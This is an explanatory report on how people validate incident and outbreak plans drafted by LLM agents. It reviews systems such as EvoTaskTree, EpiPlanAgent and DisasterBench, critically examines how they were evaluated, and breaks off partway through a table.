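# Human validation of emergency plans generated by autonomous LLM agents

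## What emergency planning agents do and what human validation means

Emergency planning agents are systems that turn a description of an incident, such as a landslide or a chemical spill, into a plan for the people who respond to it. They run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Human validation means that a qualified person, who has the power to change or reject the plan, judges that it fits the incident and that crews may carry it out. This should happen before anyone acts on the plan. Emergency services were approving plans long before LLMs existed, and their procedure shows how much checking a plan usually gets before someone signs it.

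### How emergency services plan without AI

In the United States, responders work under the Incident Command System, a common set of roles, meetings and forms. One person, the incident commander, is in charge, though on large incidents a small group from several agencies can share command. The first responder to arrive starts out as commander. Under California Highway Patrol guidance, for example, the first officer on scene usually acts as incident commander until a supervisor or senior officer takes over.

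That officer may never write the plan down. According to *Incident Action Planning*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a spoken plan can be enough for a small incident, but an incident involving hazardous materials always needs a written one.

The written document is the incident action plan. FEMA's *Incident Action Planning Guide* (2012) defines it as setting the objectives and tactics for one operational period, after which a new plan replaces it. A period typically lasts 12 to 24 hours early in a large response, and usually a week or longer once the work has turned to recovery. Counties, fire departments and police may have their own plans, and in a catastrophe hundreds of planning efforts may run at once.

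Staff review an incident action plan in several steps before anyone signs it. The operations section chief, who directs the field work, is responsible for the draft work assignments. At a tactics meeting, staff including the logistics chief and the safety officer check the drafts for gaps, duplicated work and missing resources. The safety officer analyzes the risks of each assignment, and operations staff change the tactics if necessary. The planning section then assembles the plan, and staff review it at a second meeting. On a federal disaster, the members of the Unified Coordination Group, which includes the lead state and federal officials, sign the plan. Elsewhere, the incident commander normally signs it. Many agencies require the commander to approve a written plan for every operational period, depending on how complex the incident is, according to *Incident Action Plan*, a training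 page from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group.

The signature on a plan comes last, after several people with different jobs and concerns have had a chance to object. A system that goes from incident report to finished plan in under a minute removes that chance as well as the delay, unless the agency deliberately restores their review.

### Agents, plans and approval

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task in several steps. It might query a database of available crews, draft a plan, run a check that finds a crew assigned to two jobs at once, and revise the plan. In a multi-agent system, several LLM agents with different roles pass their outputs to one another. For example, one agent might extract facts from the incident report and another might draft a plan from those facts. A planning agent is an LLM agent or multi-agent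 system whose output is a plan of action for people or machines to carry out.

The plan can be a task list, which names each action, the party responsible for it and the time limit. Incident action plans contain a similar assignment list, which FEMA calls the heart of the document. The plan can also be a decision tree, in which each node holds a question about the situation (is the slope still moving?) and the answer determines the next step. A tree can cover different ways the emergency might develop, but a reviewer has to read branches that may never be used.

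A checkpoint is a point where planning or execution stops until a person or a program has checked the work so far. A program is mostly useful there for verification, which means checking whether the plan obeys stated rules. Incident command has many rules that a short script could check in a second. Under FEMA's *Incident Action Plan (IAP)*, another training page, an objective should begin with an action verb other than "continue" or "maintain". The planning guide forbids blank boxes on the assignment list and requires the names on the organization chart to match those on the telephone list.

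Validation means judging whether a plan is right for the incident. A plan can satisfy every rule and still fail this test. For example, a correctly completed form can send the only excavator to the wrong side of the river. FEMA recognized this danger well before LLMs. Its guide makes leaders responsible for ensuring that the plan meets the needs of the incident and that the forms do not "become the primary focus of the planning process". This matters more now because an LLM can produce a well-completed form with almost no effort, even if the plan is poorly thought out.

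Approving a plan is also different from approving each action in it. When an incident commander signs a plan, crews work for the next 12 or 24 hours without asking permission for each step. This is acceptable because the crews are trained and can react to what they find. If an agency connects the agent to tools that dispatch vehicles or send evacuation messages, the same signature may set off a series of actions that nobody checks along the way. The agency can instead require a person to approve each action, which is sensible for the few that matter most. Requiring it for every action encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because someone who has to click "approve" two hundred times in a shift will probably stop reading. Legal duties may limit the agency's choice.

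### DisasterResponseGPT, an early form

Goecks and Waytowich (2023), two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, built DisasterResponseGPT, a chatbot with a long opening instruction. It has no tools and no team of agents, so by the definitions above it is a forerunner of the planning agent but not quite one itself.

The instruction contains a template for a plan of action and some FEMA material on earthquakes and landslides. A fair amount of that material is advice for residents ("Drop, Cover, and Hold On") rather than guidance for commanders. The user types in the scenario, the main objective, the available assets and the main problems. Within seconds the model returns three plans, each with main and auxiliary tasks, the assets for each task and the intended end state. The user picks one and revises it in conversation with the model. The exchange takes a few minutes.

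Goecks and Waytowich tried this with three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, on one fictional scenario. An earthquake in California has set off a landslide that destroyed houses and blocked the main road into a small city, and cracks in the hill suggest that another slide is coming. The planner has an excavation team, two search units with dogs, a medical team and a geotechnical team to assess whether the ground will hold. The main objective is to reopen the road. Goecks and Waytowich compared one human plan with three machine plans in a table, without scores from outside reviewers, and concluded that the machine plans were comparable to a human's. This is weak evidence of the plans' quality, but a fairly good illustration of what a validator has to catch.

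The GPT-4 plan would pass a simple verification because its format is right and every asset in it exists. But it lists the dog units under both clearing the road and searching the houses. A generous reader could suppose that one unit goes to each job, or that the dogs are on the road to find motorists under the debris. The plan doesn't specify which, and FEMA's guide requires an assignment list to specify exactly which unit does what. Goecks and Waytowich wrote that the GPT-4 plan, unlike the GPT-3.5 and Bard plans, did not give the same asset several tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their own table.

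The human plan also has a weakness: it sends one dog unit into the city by an "alternative route" that the scenario doesn't mention. If the route exists, this may be the best idea in any of the four plans, since survivors in the city would not have to wait for the excavators. But the unit will be stuck if there is no such route, and only someone who knows the area, or can phone someone who does, can check.

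The opening instruction also required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable. Those are validation questions, so the model was assessing its own plans. In one GPT-3.5 transcript, the justification for feasibility is that the plan uses all the available assets to restore access "within a time frame", with no number of hours given.

These models are long obsolete, and a current one might well keep the dogs off the road. Later research systems such as EvoTaskTree and EpiPlanAgent also use agents instead of a single prompted chatbot. The reviewer's job has changed less, because these systems still quickly produce fluent plans, often with a justification, and a person still has to decide whether they are right.

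### What emergency services use in late 2026

Much of the AI offered to emergency services does work other than planning, such as writing public alerts or sorting incoming information. The evidence of actual use varies a lot by type.

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager published a chatbot-generated graphic to warn the public where a jet of high winds might hit Alabama. The graphic was wrong. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) attributes the story to Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who heard it from a meteorologist. A human was in charge throughout, since a person requested the graphic, received it and published it. Bittle writes that most agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think its use is probably already pervasive in state and local disaster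 departments.

Sorting tools could help emergency staff handle the flood of messages in a disaster. Researchers at Texas A&M have trained a model to label social media posts by type of event, whether they are informative, and the kind of humanitarian information they contain, so that staff can find damage reports or calls for rescue. According to Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026), the system is still under development and has not been used in an active disaster. The team wants to turn it into an agent that emergency staff can talk to.

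*As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) describes a product closer to planning. The company Ready2Go is developing a platform that would use AI to help match requests for assistance with available resources. Deciding who gets which resource is a large part of any incident plan.

FEMA has tried generative AI on a different kind of plan. Its pilot, outlined in the agency's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*, was meant to help communities produce hazard mitigation plans, which are long-term documents about reducing damage from future disasters. Reviewers don't have to check these plans during an emergency. In 2024, FedScoop reported that the agency still appeared to be in a preliminary phase with the technology.

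The most ambitious announcement comes from the United Arab Emirates, where the head of the new federal ambulance and civil defence authority said, "We are transforming our operations to use agentic AI" (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE turns to AI to fight fires*). Every civil defence directorate will have an "AI ambassador" to look for good uses of the technology. The projects on show were a drone that maps burning buildings, a wristband that monitors firefighters' vital signs, and a set of small drones and rovers that search collapsed buildings. These gather and relay information, so a commander would still have to make the plan.

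The most useful survey for the United States as a whole is *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND. Jensen and colleagues counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies with potential relevance to the field, 53 percent of them for response, but did not observe which products agencies use or how well they work. The evidence they had suggested that most state and local emergency offices are in the earliest stages of adoption. They think researchers still need to establish, among other things, whether LLMs can effectively support emergency management tasks at all.

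There is real demand for planning tools. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) drew on workshops and interviews with 49 participants, who put planning and situational awareness among the most pressing needs that AI might meet. The same report records worries about lost oversight and impaired human judgment, and describes adoption as "latent". None of these reporters and researchers describes an agency that carried out an incident plan written by an LLM agent. This is only weak evidence that no agency has done so, given what Myers says about quiet use of chatbots.

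### Why emergencies make validation hard

Staff have little time to review plans. With a 12-hour operational period, they have to draft, review and sign the next plan while crews are still carrying out the current one. An agent cuts drafting to seconds but doesn't shorten the review. Staff may even have more to read, since an agent can produce three plans almost as quickly as one.

A plan may also have only one reader. Greenberg and Anderson report that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. At least until help arrives, such an agency has no safety officer or logistics chief to attend the meetings. A planning agent would probably save the most work in these agencies, but they also have the fewest people to check its plans.

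FEMA acknowledges in its guide that accurate, reliable awareness of the situation is often hard to obtain in the first hours. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins of the International Association of Emergency Managers told Daftari that agencies make this worse by keeping information to themselves. Under the guide, planners who lack a fact for the assignment list write "UNK" or "TBD" in the box, so the reader can see that information is missing. An LLM can fill the same box with something plausible, which hides the fact that it is missing. A validator therefore has to compare the plan with the incident itself and not only with the report given to the agent, which may be mistaken or hours old. A sales demonstration is unlikely to show how well validators can do this, since vendors often use controlled scenarios and clean data, according to Flynn-Nevins.

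Most of the products that Jensen and colleagues surveyed stop working without a network connection, which disasters often cut. Kates and Martuscello argue in *Keeping humans in the loop* that emergency managers must still be able to do the work by hand or by some other method. That ability matters for validation even when the network is up, because a person who can no longer write a plan will struggle to judge one.

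Some actions also cannot be reversed. A commander who has sent a crew under an unstable slope cannot undo the order once the slope moves, so the usual way of improving software, which is to release it, watch for errors and fix them, does not work here. Rejecting a plan is not automatically safe either, because lost time cannot be recovered. People in the destroyed houses have only so many hours, and some may die if a reviewer rejects a workable plan to wait for a better one.

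Even afterwards, the outcome is weak evidence of whether the approval was right. Suppose the commander at the landslide approves clearing the road first, the hill holds, and rescuers later find four people alive in the houses. Perhaps an earlier search would have found six, or perhaps one more heavy machine would have collapsed the hill and the plan was reckless. The commander can't rerun the incident with the other plan to compare. An approver can therefore sign hundreds of plans and learn little about their own judgment, and an agency can use an agent for years without knowing whether it helps. Exercises and simulated incidents are artificial, but they let people try several plans on the same facts.

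## How agents turn an incident report into a decision tree or task list

DisasterResponseGPT went from scenario to finished plan in one step. When its GPT-4 plan assigned the dog units to two jobs, a reviewer could not see where the mistake started. Later systems split the work into steps, such as identifying the type of incident and then choosing actions for it, and keep the output of each one. A reviewer can in principle read those outputs to find where the plan went wrong.

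EvoTaskTree, which plans for accidents at nuclear power plants, and EpiPlanAgent, which plans for outbreaks of infectious disease, both turn an incident report into a decision tree or task list. The main difference for someone who has to approve the plan is how much of it people wrote before the incident. EvoTaskTree's agents write the plan using past cases as examples, whereas EpiPlanAgent selects measures from official guidelines.

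### Event trees

EvoTaskTree takes its structure from the event tree, a branching diagram used in risk analysis that starts from one accident and follows the success or failure of each safety measure to an outcome. For a reactor, the outcome is either a safe recovery or core damage, according to *Event tree*, a glossary page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The branches of a decision tree show responders what to do next, rather than whether equipment works.

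Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees*, explain the idea with a simplified reactor. A large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. In this example, the core avoids a meltdown only if two systems both work: a safety injection system, which pumps replacement water into the reactor, and a containment spray system, which sprays water inside the building around it.

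The frequency of any path through the tree is

frequency of path = λ × (Pᵢ for each barrier that works, multiplied together) × (1 − Pᵢ for each barrier that fails, multiplied together)

where λ is the number of such accidents per year and Pᵢ is the probability that barrier i works. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently. That is a strong assumption, since a single power failure could stop both sets of pumps.

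Suppose, only for illustration, that injection works 99 percent of the time and the spray 98 percent. Then 10,000 accidents would divide among the four paths as follows.

| Injection | Spray | Frequency | Out of 10,000 accidents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | λ × P₁ × P₂ | 9,702 | No meltdown |
| Works | Fails | λ × P₁ × (1 − P₂) | 198 | Meltdown |
| Fails | Works | λ × (1 − P₁) × P₂ | 98 | Meltdown |
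| Fails | Fails | λ × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) | 2 | Meltdown |

The tree that Xiao and colleagues drew leaves out the path where injection fails and the spray works. With the numbers above, their tree would give 200 meltdowns instead of 298. An analyst can reasonably merge the two paths where injection fails, since the core melts either way, but the merged path then needs the frequency λ × (1 − P₁). Theirs has the much smaller frequency of both barriers failing. The error doesn't affect their tests, because EvoTaskTree's agents never calculate frequencies. Still, specialists missed a branch in a tree with only two barriers, and they weren't working during an emergency. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by checking that the frequencies of all the paths add up to λ.

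Xiao and colleagues argue that planning for an unexpected accident amounts to building its event tree quickly. Despite its name, EvoTaskTree produces something closer to a task list than to a decision tree. It keeps the event tree's headings, which are the safety functions in the order they should happen, and turns them into a list of actions. If every barrier succeeds, P₁ and P₂ are both 1 and the probability of a meltdown is zero, but no plan can guarantee this. Operators can start the injection pump as instructed and find that it doesn't run. They then need the failure branch, which EvoTaskTree doesn't generate.

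### How EvoTaskTree builds a plan

The system has six agents, all running on the same model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) with different instructions. They work in pairs, with an executor that produces an answer and a validator that judges it. The work has three steps, shown here with Xiao and colleagues' example, in which a main steam line breaks and a steam generator tube ruptures at the same time.

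1. **Sub-events.** From the name and description of the accident, the executor lists the more specific forms it could take. Here these are the rupture of one tube, the rupture of several tubes and the complete severance of a tube.
2. **Headings.** The executor also receives an account of how the accident unfolds and how the plant responds. It lists the headings of the event tree in order. The example has eight, starting with the emergency shutdown of the reactor and ending with the return to normal coolant charging.
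3. **Recommendations.** The executor receives everything so far and writes the operators' actions. The example has six, starting with confirming the alarm and the type of accident.

Two of the eight headings, isolating the main feedwater system and restoring normal coolant charging, have no matching action. Anyone could find that gap in a minute by comparing the headings with the actions. Another problem takes some knowledge of reactors to notice. The plan requires operators to make sure that auxiliary feedwater is reaching "the steam generator", without specifying which one. Reactors of this type usually have two to four steam generators, and operators normally stop feeding a broken one.

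The agents learn from past cases without changes to the underlying model. Each step has a record library of correct answers and an experience base of wrong ones. When a new case arrives, the system converts its description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar entry in each store, and adds the two entries to the executor's prompt as examples. Both stores start empty. During training, the executor retries each case until the validator accepts an answer, and the rejected answers go into the experience base.

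The recommendation step took many tries. After 31 training cases, the experience base held about 165 wrong answers in one version of the experiment and about 250 in another, or roughly five to eight for every accepted answer.

The validator's instructions are to judge whether the recommendations match the operators' actual ones, but Xiao and colleagues don't make clear whether it can see a reference answer. If it can, the same check wouldn't be possible during a real accident, when there is no reference answer. If it can't, one copy of GPT-4o is judging another on much the same information, and it may well miss the executor's mistakes. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) draws a similar distinction. An agent that reviews a plan can correct a calculation or notice an assignment that the planner overlooked in the existing reports, but when information is missing,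 it matters whether the reviewer has access to the original sources.

The validators also seem to be little used after training. As Xiao and colleagues describe the procedure, the executor answers a test case directly from the retrieved examples, without the loop of rejection and retry. Validation in EvoTaskTree therefore mostly fills the two stores and doesn't check the plan that operators would receive.

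### How well EvoTaskTree did

The data consist of 38 cases covering 11 types of accident. For the headings and recommendations, 31 cases were for training and 7 for testing. The sub-event step had only 13 cases, 3 of them for testing. Experts annotated the test results, and each answer counted as correct or incorrect.

Xiao and colleagues ran each method with and without written reasons in the validator's feedback. The table gives the better of the two GPT-4o results. The middle column shows results for GPT-4o with the agents' role instructions but without the stores of past cases.

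| Step | Simple task description | Role instructions only | EvoTaskTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-events | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Headings | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Recommendations | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The abstract's claim of "up to 100%" accuracy rests on the three sub-event cases. A system that was right only half the time would get all three right one time in eight. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range of true success rates that fit a small sample, runs from about 44 to 100 percent for 3 of 3 and from about 49 to 97 percent for 6 of 7. These results are therefore compatible with a very good system and also with one that fails on about half of all accidents.

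Picking the better version after seeing the test results also slightly inflates the system's scores. The sub-event score drops to 2 of 3 when reasons are included, and the heading score drops to 5 of 7 when they are left out.

The stores of past cases produced their most convincing gain on the headings, raising the score from 3 to 6. A model that has only a description will struggle to get the order right, and a similar worked case plausibly helps a lot. On the recommendations, the stores added one correct case, and none with the older GPT-3.5. Most of the improvement in the recommendations came from better instructions.

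The recommendation score has a bigger problem, which is that it covers only the first step. Xiao and colleagues limited it this way because the input texts were so long that GPT-4o sometimes stopped partway through its answer. In their printed example, the first step is to confirm that the alarm is on and that the accident is what it appears to be. Getting this right in six cases out of seven is almost no evidence that the other steps are right. The rule also seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper, which gives zero to some answers from the weaker prompts that contained only the first step, emergency shutdown.

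Xiao and colleagues also tested each store separately. The record library alone did better than the experience base alone on most tasks, which suggests that the system benefits mainly from having a similar correct answer to imitate. If so, it will probably help least with an accident unlike any in its library. The test cases come from the same collection of 11 accident types, and the paper has no separate test on a type missing from the stores, although the abstract refers to "previously unencountered incident scenarios".

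### How EpiPlanAgent selects official measures

*EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the city's center for disease control built around the model DeepSeek-V3. Its knowledge base leaves less for the model to invent. It covers eight diseases and draws on more than 40 official documents and internal guidelines from national, city and district agencies. Each record specifies what triggers one measure, what the work involves, who is responsible at high and at low risk levels, how long they have, and when the task is finished.

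In one case that Mao and colleagues describe, doctors diagnosed a 24-year-old student with dengue, a mosquito-borne virus, while she was visiting another province, but she might have caught it at home. The model first picks the disease from the list of eight. An ordinary program then fetches every measure filed under that name. Because the program looks up an exact name instead of searching for similar text, it can't return half of the dengue file or mix in measures for cholera.

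Next, the model breaks the triggers into separate questions, such as whether there is a confirmed case, and answers each one from the report. Mao and colleagues call the result a structured case. The model uses these answers to select the measures that apply and returns them as a task list, with a responsible party and a time limit for each. The student's case produced 13 tasks. The district was to send a team within 2 hours. Investigators had 24 hours to trace where the student had been and mark out risk areas around her home and workplace. Staff had 48 hours to collect mosquito samples, and emergency mosquito control was to show an effect within 3 days.

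The system can revise the list when results come back from the field. The student had not left the city in the 14 days before she fell ill, so local infection looked more likely. Investigators had also found mosquito numbers above the safety threshold around the company where she was an intern. The second list had five tasks, including comparing the virus's genes with local and imported strains and keeping people with the same exposure under medical observation for 14 days. It didn't include mosquito control, the most obvious response to a high mosquito count. The mosquito control task from the first list presumably still applied, since the prompt asks for the "next round" of tasks. But someone who saw only the second list couldn't tell whether it added to the first or replaced it, and might call off the spraying.

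This design lets a reviewer trace each task to an official record and compare the wording. The model is told to select from the official measures, but models don't always follow instructions. A short program could run the same comparison and reject any task without a matching record. Mao and colleagues mention automated consistency checks but don't describe one at this step.

The early steps are riskier. The prompt for identifying the disease lists the eight names but has no option for "none of these". The system could match a case of Zika to the dengue file, since the same kind of mosquito carries both, and produce a well-organized plan for the wrong disease. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed knowledge base limits the system's use against new pathogens, and that a lot depends on identifying the disease correctly.

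The structured case has a similar weakness. The example answers in its prompt are only "Yes" and "No", with no equivalent of "UNK", which planners following FEMA's guide write when they lack a fact. If the report doesn't mention suspected cases and the model answers "No", any measure that only a suspected case would trigger will probably be missing from the plan. The final task list won't show this gap, so a reviewer has to read the structured case as well.

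### What EpiPlanAgent's evaluation measured

Mao and colleagues recruited 25 public health and emergency management professionals with an average of 8.5 years' experience in this kind of planning. They wrote 16 outbreak scenarios, two for each disease. Three outside experts scored each plan by the percentage of essential actions it included, using a checklist from national guidelines. Plans written by hand scored 68.7 percent on average, compared with 78.0 percent for the system's first list and 82.4 percent for its revised list. Writing a plan took an average of 24.5 minutes by hand and 1.5 minutes with the system.

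These differences are large, and some of the benefit is probably real. But the checklist and the system's knowledge base both come from official guidelines, so the test mainly shows how well the system retrieves and copies official measures. The people working by hand could also consult guidelines, but had to search for them. The finding that the system omits fewer required steps than a professional searching through documents is useful, but the checklist can't measure whether the plan suits the outbreak.

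What surprises me less than it might is the gain over manual planning; the omissions are more interesting.

The system left out more than one in six of the essential actions, even though its prompt included every official measure for the disease. Either the knowledge base lacks some of these actions, or the model dropped them when determining which triggers applied. Mao and colleagues don't break down the omissions by cause, which would help a reviewer know where to look for them.

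The score also doesn't penalize harmful or unnecessary tasks. A system that returned the whole dengue file for every dengue case would probably score close to 100 percent. In a real outbreak, those extra tasks would take staff away from urgent work and might put people under medical observation for no reason.

The revised score of 82.4 percent depends on feedback from a simulated expert, and Mao and colleagues don't explain how they produced that feedback. If it pointed out missing checklist items, an improvement was almost guaranteed. The first list's score of 78.0 percent is the fairer comparison with manual planning, and it is still about nine points higher.

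The time saving is harder to interpret. The clock ran until the task list was final, but it is unclear whether that includes a person reading it. A person could not check 13 tasks against an incident report in 1.5 minutes. The 1.5 minutes reported for the revised list also can't cover both rounds, because the first list alone took 1.8 minutes. If the two times should be added, the total is 3.3 minutes, and ten minutes of careful review would still bring it to only a little over half the manual time. The paper's abstract gives the saving as 93.9 percent, but its conclusion gives 61.8 percent without explaining the difference. The lower figure would mean that each plan took about 9.4 minutes.

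It is also unclear which participants used the system. Mao and colleagues write that they randomly split the participants into a manual group and a system group, but their breakdown by seniority lists all 25 as users of the system. If everyone used both methods, practice on the manual plans could have helped them with the later system plans.

With the system, senior staff scored 83.5 percent and junior staff 81.7 percent. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that the system brings junior staff up to the level of senior ones. They may be right, but they give no manual scores by seniority for comparison. Users may instead have changed the plan so little that their experience hardly affected it. One might expect eight senior professionals to have noticed more of the missing actions, if the procedure gave them the chance.

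### A tree that people fixed in advance

An agency can also have people write the whole tree beforehand and let the AI choose only the branches. Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, tested such a system at Cranfield University in the UK. Their tree has five levels. In the first three, the AI judges whether a social media post is informative, what kind of humanitarian information it contains, and how severe the damage is. In the last two, it judges damage in satellite and drone images.

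At each level, a classifier for images or text gives a confidence score for each possible answer, and a separate agent then picks an answer or requests another sample. The agent learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), gaining one point for a correct answer and losing five for a wrong one and one for each request for more data. No part of the system uses an LLM.

The agent was right 88 percent of the time, against 63.3 percent for 61 people with experience of disasters as victims, volunteers or professionals. Most of this lead came from the classifiers, because the participants didn't see the classifiers' scores, and a simple program that always took the classifier's top answer was right 82 percent of the time. The result therefore isn't good evidence that the agent makes better emergency decisions than people do.

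The classifiers also had an advantage because they had learned the study's labels, some of which are odd. Dcruz and colleagues counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. A person who used these words in their ordinary sense would lose points. Because each level used a randomly chosen record, the five answers in one run could concern different disasters. The test measures how well people and programs label separate posts and pictures, not how well they decide where to send a rescue team.

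Dcruz and colleagues' results are also inconsistent. They report an accuracy of 88 percent, but also report that 1,736 of 1,809 runs (96 percent) had a perfect score.

The fixed tree is still useful for validation. Leaving aside requests for more data, this one has only 64 combinations of answers, so experts could review them all months before a disaster. During the disaster, a reviewer would only have to check that the agent had chosen the right branch. With EvoTaskTree, the reviewer has to check both the headings and the actions during the accident. EpiPlanAgent falls between the two because officials have already approved the individual measures, but nobody has approved the selection. The drawback of a fixed tree is that it has no branch for a situation its designers didn't foresee.

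### When the score measures the wording

Splitting the work among several agents may also make plans more consistent. Drammeh (2025) makes this claim about computer system failures in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, based on 348 trials with a test framework called MyAntFarm.ai. Every trial used the same incident, in which a login service starts failing after an update and the right response is to go back to the previous version and check the database connections.

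A third of the trials simulated a manual baseline, with estimated timings and no recommended actions. In another third, a very small model, TinyLlama, received one prompt asking for a diagnosis, a plan and a risk assessment. In the remaining third, the same model did these tasks over three successive prompts. The single prompt scored 0.403 on average and the three-prompt version 0.692, with an identical score in all 116 of its trials. Drammeh concludes that the three-prompt version is ready for production use, with quality that a company could guarantee by contract.

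What the score measures matters a great deal here. A program calculates it as

score = 0.4 × validity + 0.3 × specificity + 0.3 × correctness

A plan is valid if its actions contain no impossible values, contradictions or malformed commands. Every output passed this check, so even a plan that only advised staff to "investigate" got 0.40 for validity. Specificity is scored by searching the text for details such as version numbers and command names. Correctness is scored in five bands, based on the share of words from the known solution that appear in the action.

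An action can score well under this scoring even if it is wrong. The instruction "Never rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0" is the opposite of the solution, but it gets full marks for specificity because it contains a version number, and 0.75 for correctness because it contains five of the nine words in the reference answer. As the only action in a plan, it would score 0.925, well above the multi-agent system's 0.692.

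The comparison may also have been uneven. In the prompts Drammeh prints, the previous version number appears in the context for the risk assessment but not in the single-agent prompt. If those prompts are complete, the single agent had no way to know the number that earns a higher score.

The constant score is also limited evidence of reliability, since a system can be consistently wrong. The model ran with a setting that normally makes its wording vary, so identical scores may reflect a fixed random seed, repeated text or the coarse scoring bands. Drammeh doesn't establish which. Drammeh acknowledges that one scenario is not enough and that no human experts had checked the scores, and planned a study to have 10 to 15 practitioners rate the outputs.

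Newer work on computer incidents looks more at what a plan does. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) judges its agent by how long the network takes to recover. It reports a recovery time 23 percent shorter than with the frontier models used for comparison, but calls for more realistic time estimates. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a system that tests commands in a digital twin, a working copy of the network, before anyone runs them on the real one. A plan that told staff never to restore the old version would fail such a test, even if it contained many of the right words. Emergency planners can simulate a flood or an evacuation, but much less exactly than engineers can copy a network, so a plan that works in the simulation may still fail in a real emergency.

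## What tests show about the reliability of planning agents

The tests of EvoTaskTree and EpiPlanAgent were too small to show how often an agent fails or which mistakes it makes most often. Benchmarks are better for this because researchers can give the same few hundred tasks to many models and compare each answer with an expert-approved one. However, the tasks are simpler than a real emergency, and someone has to decide in advance what counts as right.

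### DisasterBench

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can link software tools for disaster work. The 26 tools include ones that predict flood depth, map landslides, assess damage to buildings and count crowds in bad weather. A model reads a request in ordinary language and a description of every tool, then returns a plan that lists which tools to run, in what order and with what inputs.

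Such a plan sets out steps for computers to produce information rather than directions for crews, so a DisasterBench score doesn't measure how likely an incident action plan is to be right. But any planning agent connected to tools needs to be able to plan these steps, and an error in a flood map can easily end up in orders based on it.

Chen and colleagues drew up 81 permitted connections between the tools. They took valid plans from this network and had GPT-4o write a request to fit each one. People with backgrounds in remote sensing and disaster management then checked, in two rounds, that each request matched its plan and didn't reveal the tools' names. Of the 233 tasks, 35 need a single tool, 166 need a chain of steps, and 32 branch, with one output feeding several later steps. The longest plan has nine steps, but the average is about 2.5 and only three plans have five or more.

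Chen and colleagues tested 14 models with five planning methods. A plan counted as correct only if every step, input and dependency exactly matched the reference plan. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

| Method | How the model plans | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Returns the plan at once | 44.9 | 54.1 | 68.2 |
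| Chain of thought | Reasons in writing, then returns the plan | 51.4 | 62.2 | 72.5 |
| ReAct | Alternates between reasoning and choosing the next tool | 54.3 | 64.4 | 70.0 |
| Tree of thought | Drafts several continuations and keeps the best | 46.9 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Reasoning via planning | Searches many partial plans and scores them | 41.2 | 65.7 | 72.1 |

The best result was 171 correct plans out of 233 (73.4 percent). GPT-5.4's best result was 65.7 percent, and the smallest model got only nine plans right with its worst method. The choice of model matters much more than the choice of method. Gemini solved only two more tasks with tree search than with ordinary written reasoning. Tree search involves some randomness and Chen and colleagues ran it once, so a second run could reverse the order.

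However, the software around a model can greatly affect its score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57.9 percent with direct prompting but only 36.1 percent when it reasoned in writing first, mostly because it then filled in the plan's fields incorrectly. When Chen and colleagues switched on a setting that forces the output into the right format, the same model with the same prompt scored 62.2 percent. An agency choosing a product should therefore test the product itself, because the published score of the model inside it may be much higher or lower than the product's.

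Accuracy fell sharply beyond two steps with every method. Gemini was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but got about 53 to 61 percent of four-step plans right, depending on the method. Only three tasks were longer, too few to show how accuracy changes beyond four steps.

### Where plans first go wrong

An error in a plan often causes later ones, so counting every error would exaggerate how many separate mistakes the model made. Chen and colleagues therefore find the First Point of Failure. A program compares the plan with the reference step by step and stops at the first difference. At each step it checks the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the dependencies on earlier steps. It assigns the difference to one of three classes.

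| Class | Meaning | Share of all 8,523 failures | Gemini with tree search (62 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mismatch | The step uses the wrong tool | 48.8% | 34 |
| Parameter binding error | The tool is right, but an input, output or dependency is wrong | 35.8% | 26 |
| Structural error | The plan stops early, has extra steps at the end or is unreadable | 15.4% | 2 |

The last column is more useful to a reviewer than the overall shares, which include many failures by small models. The best model's plans contain almost no structural errors, which are the easiest kind for a script to catch. Nearly all of its remaining failures look like proper plans. In 21 of the 62 failures, every tool was correct and in the correct order.

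The method inflates the share of tool mismatches. If a model adds an unnecessary step at the start, every later tool is one place out, and the program records a tool mismatch at step one even if the rest of the plan is fine. It counts extra steps as structural failures only when they come at the very end. Some of the recorded tool mismatches are therefore plans with a step too many or too few.

A plan can include all the right tools and still fail. One small example is based on a task described in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on 183 of the DisasterBench tasks.

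| Step | Tool | Input in the reference plan | Input in the wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces an image of the area | Details from the request | Details from the request |
| 2 | Outlines objects in an image | Image from step 1 | Image from step 1 |
| 3 | Outlines landslides in an image | Image from step 1 | Object map from step 2 |

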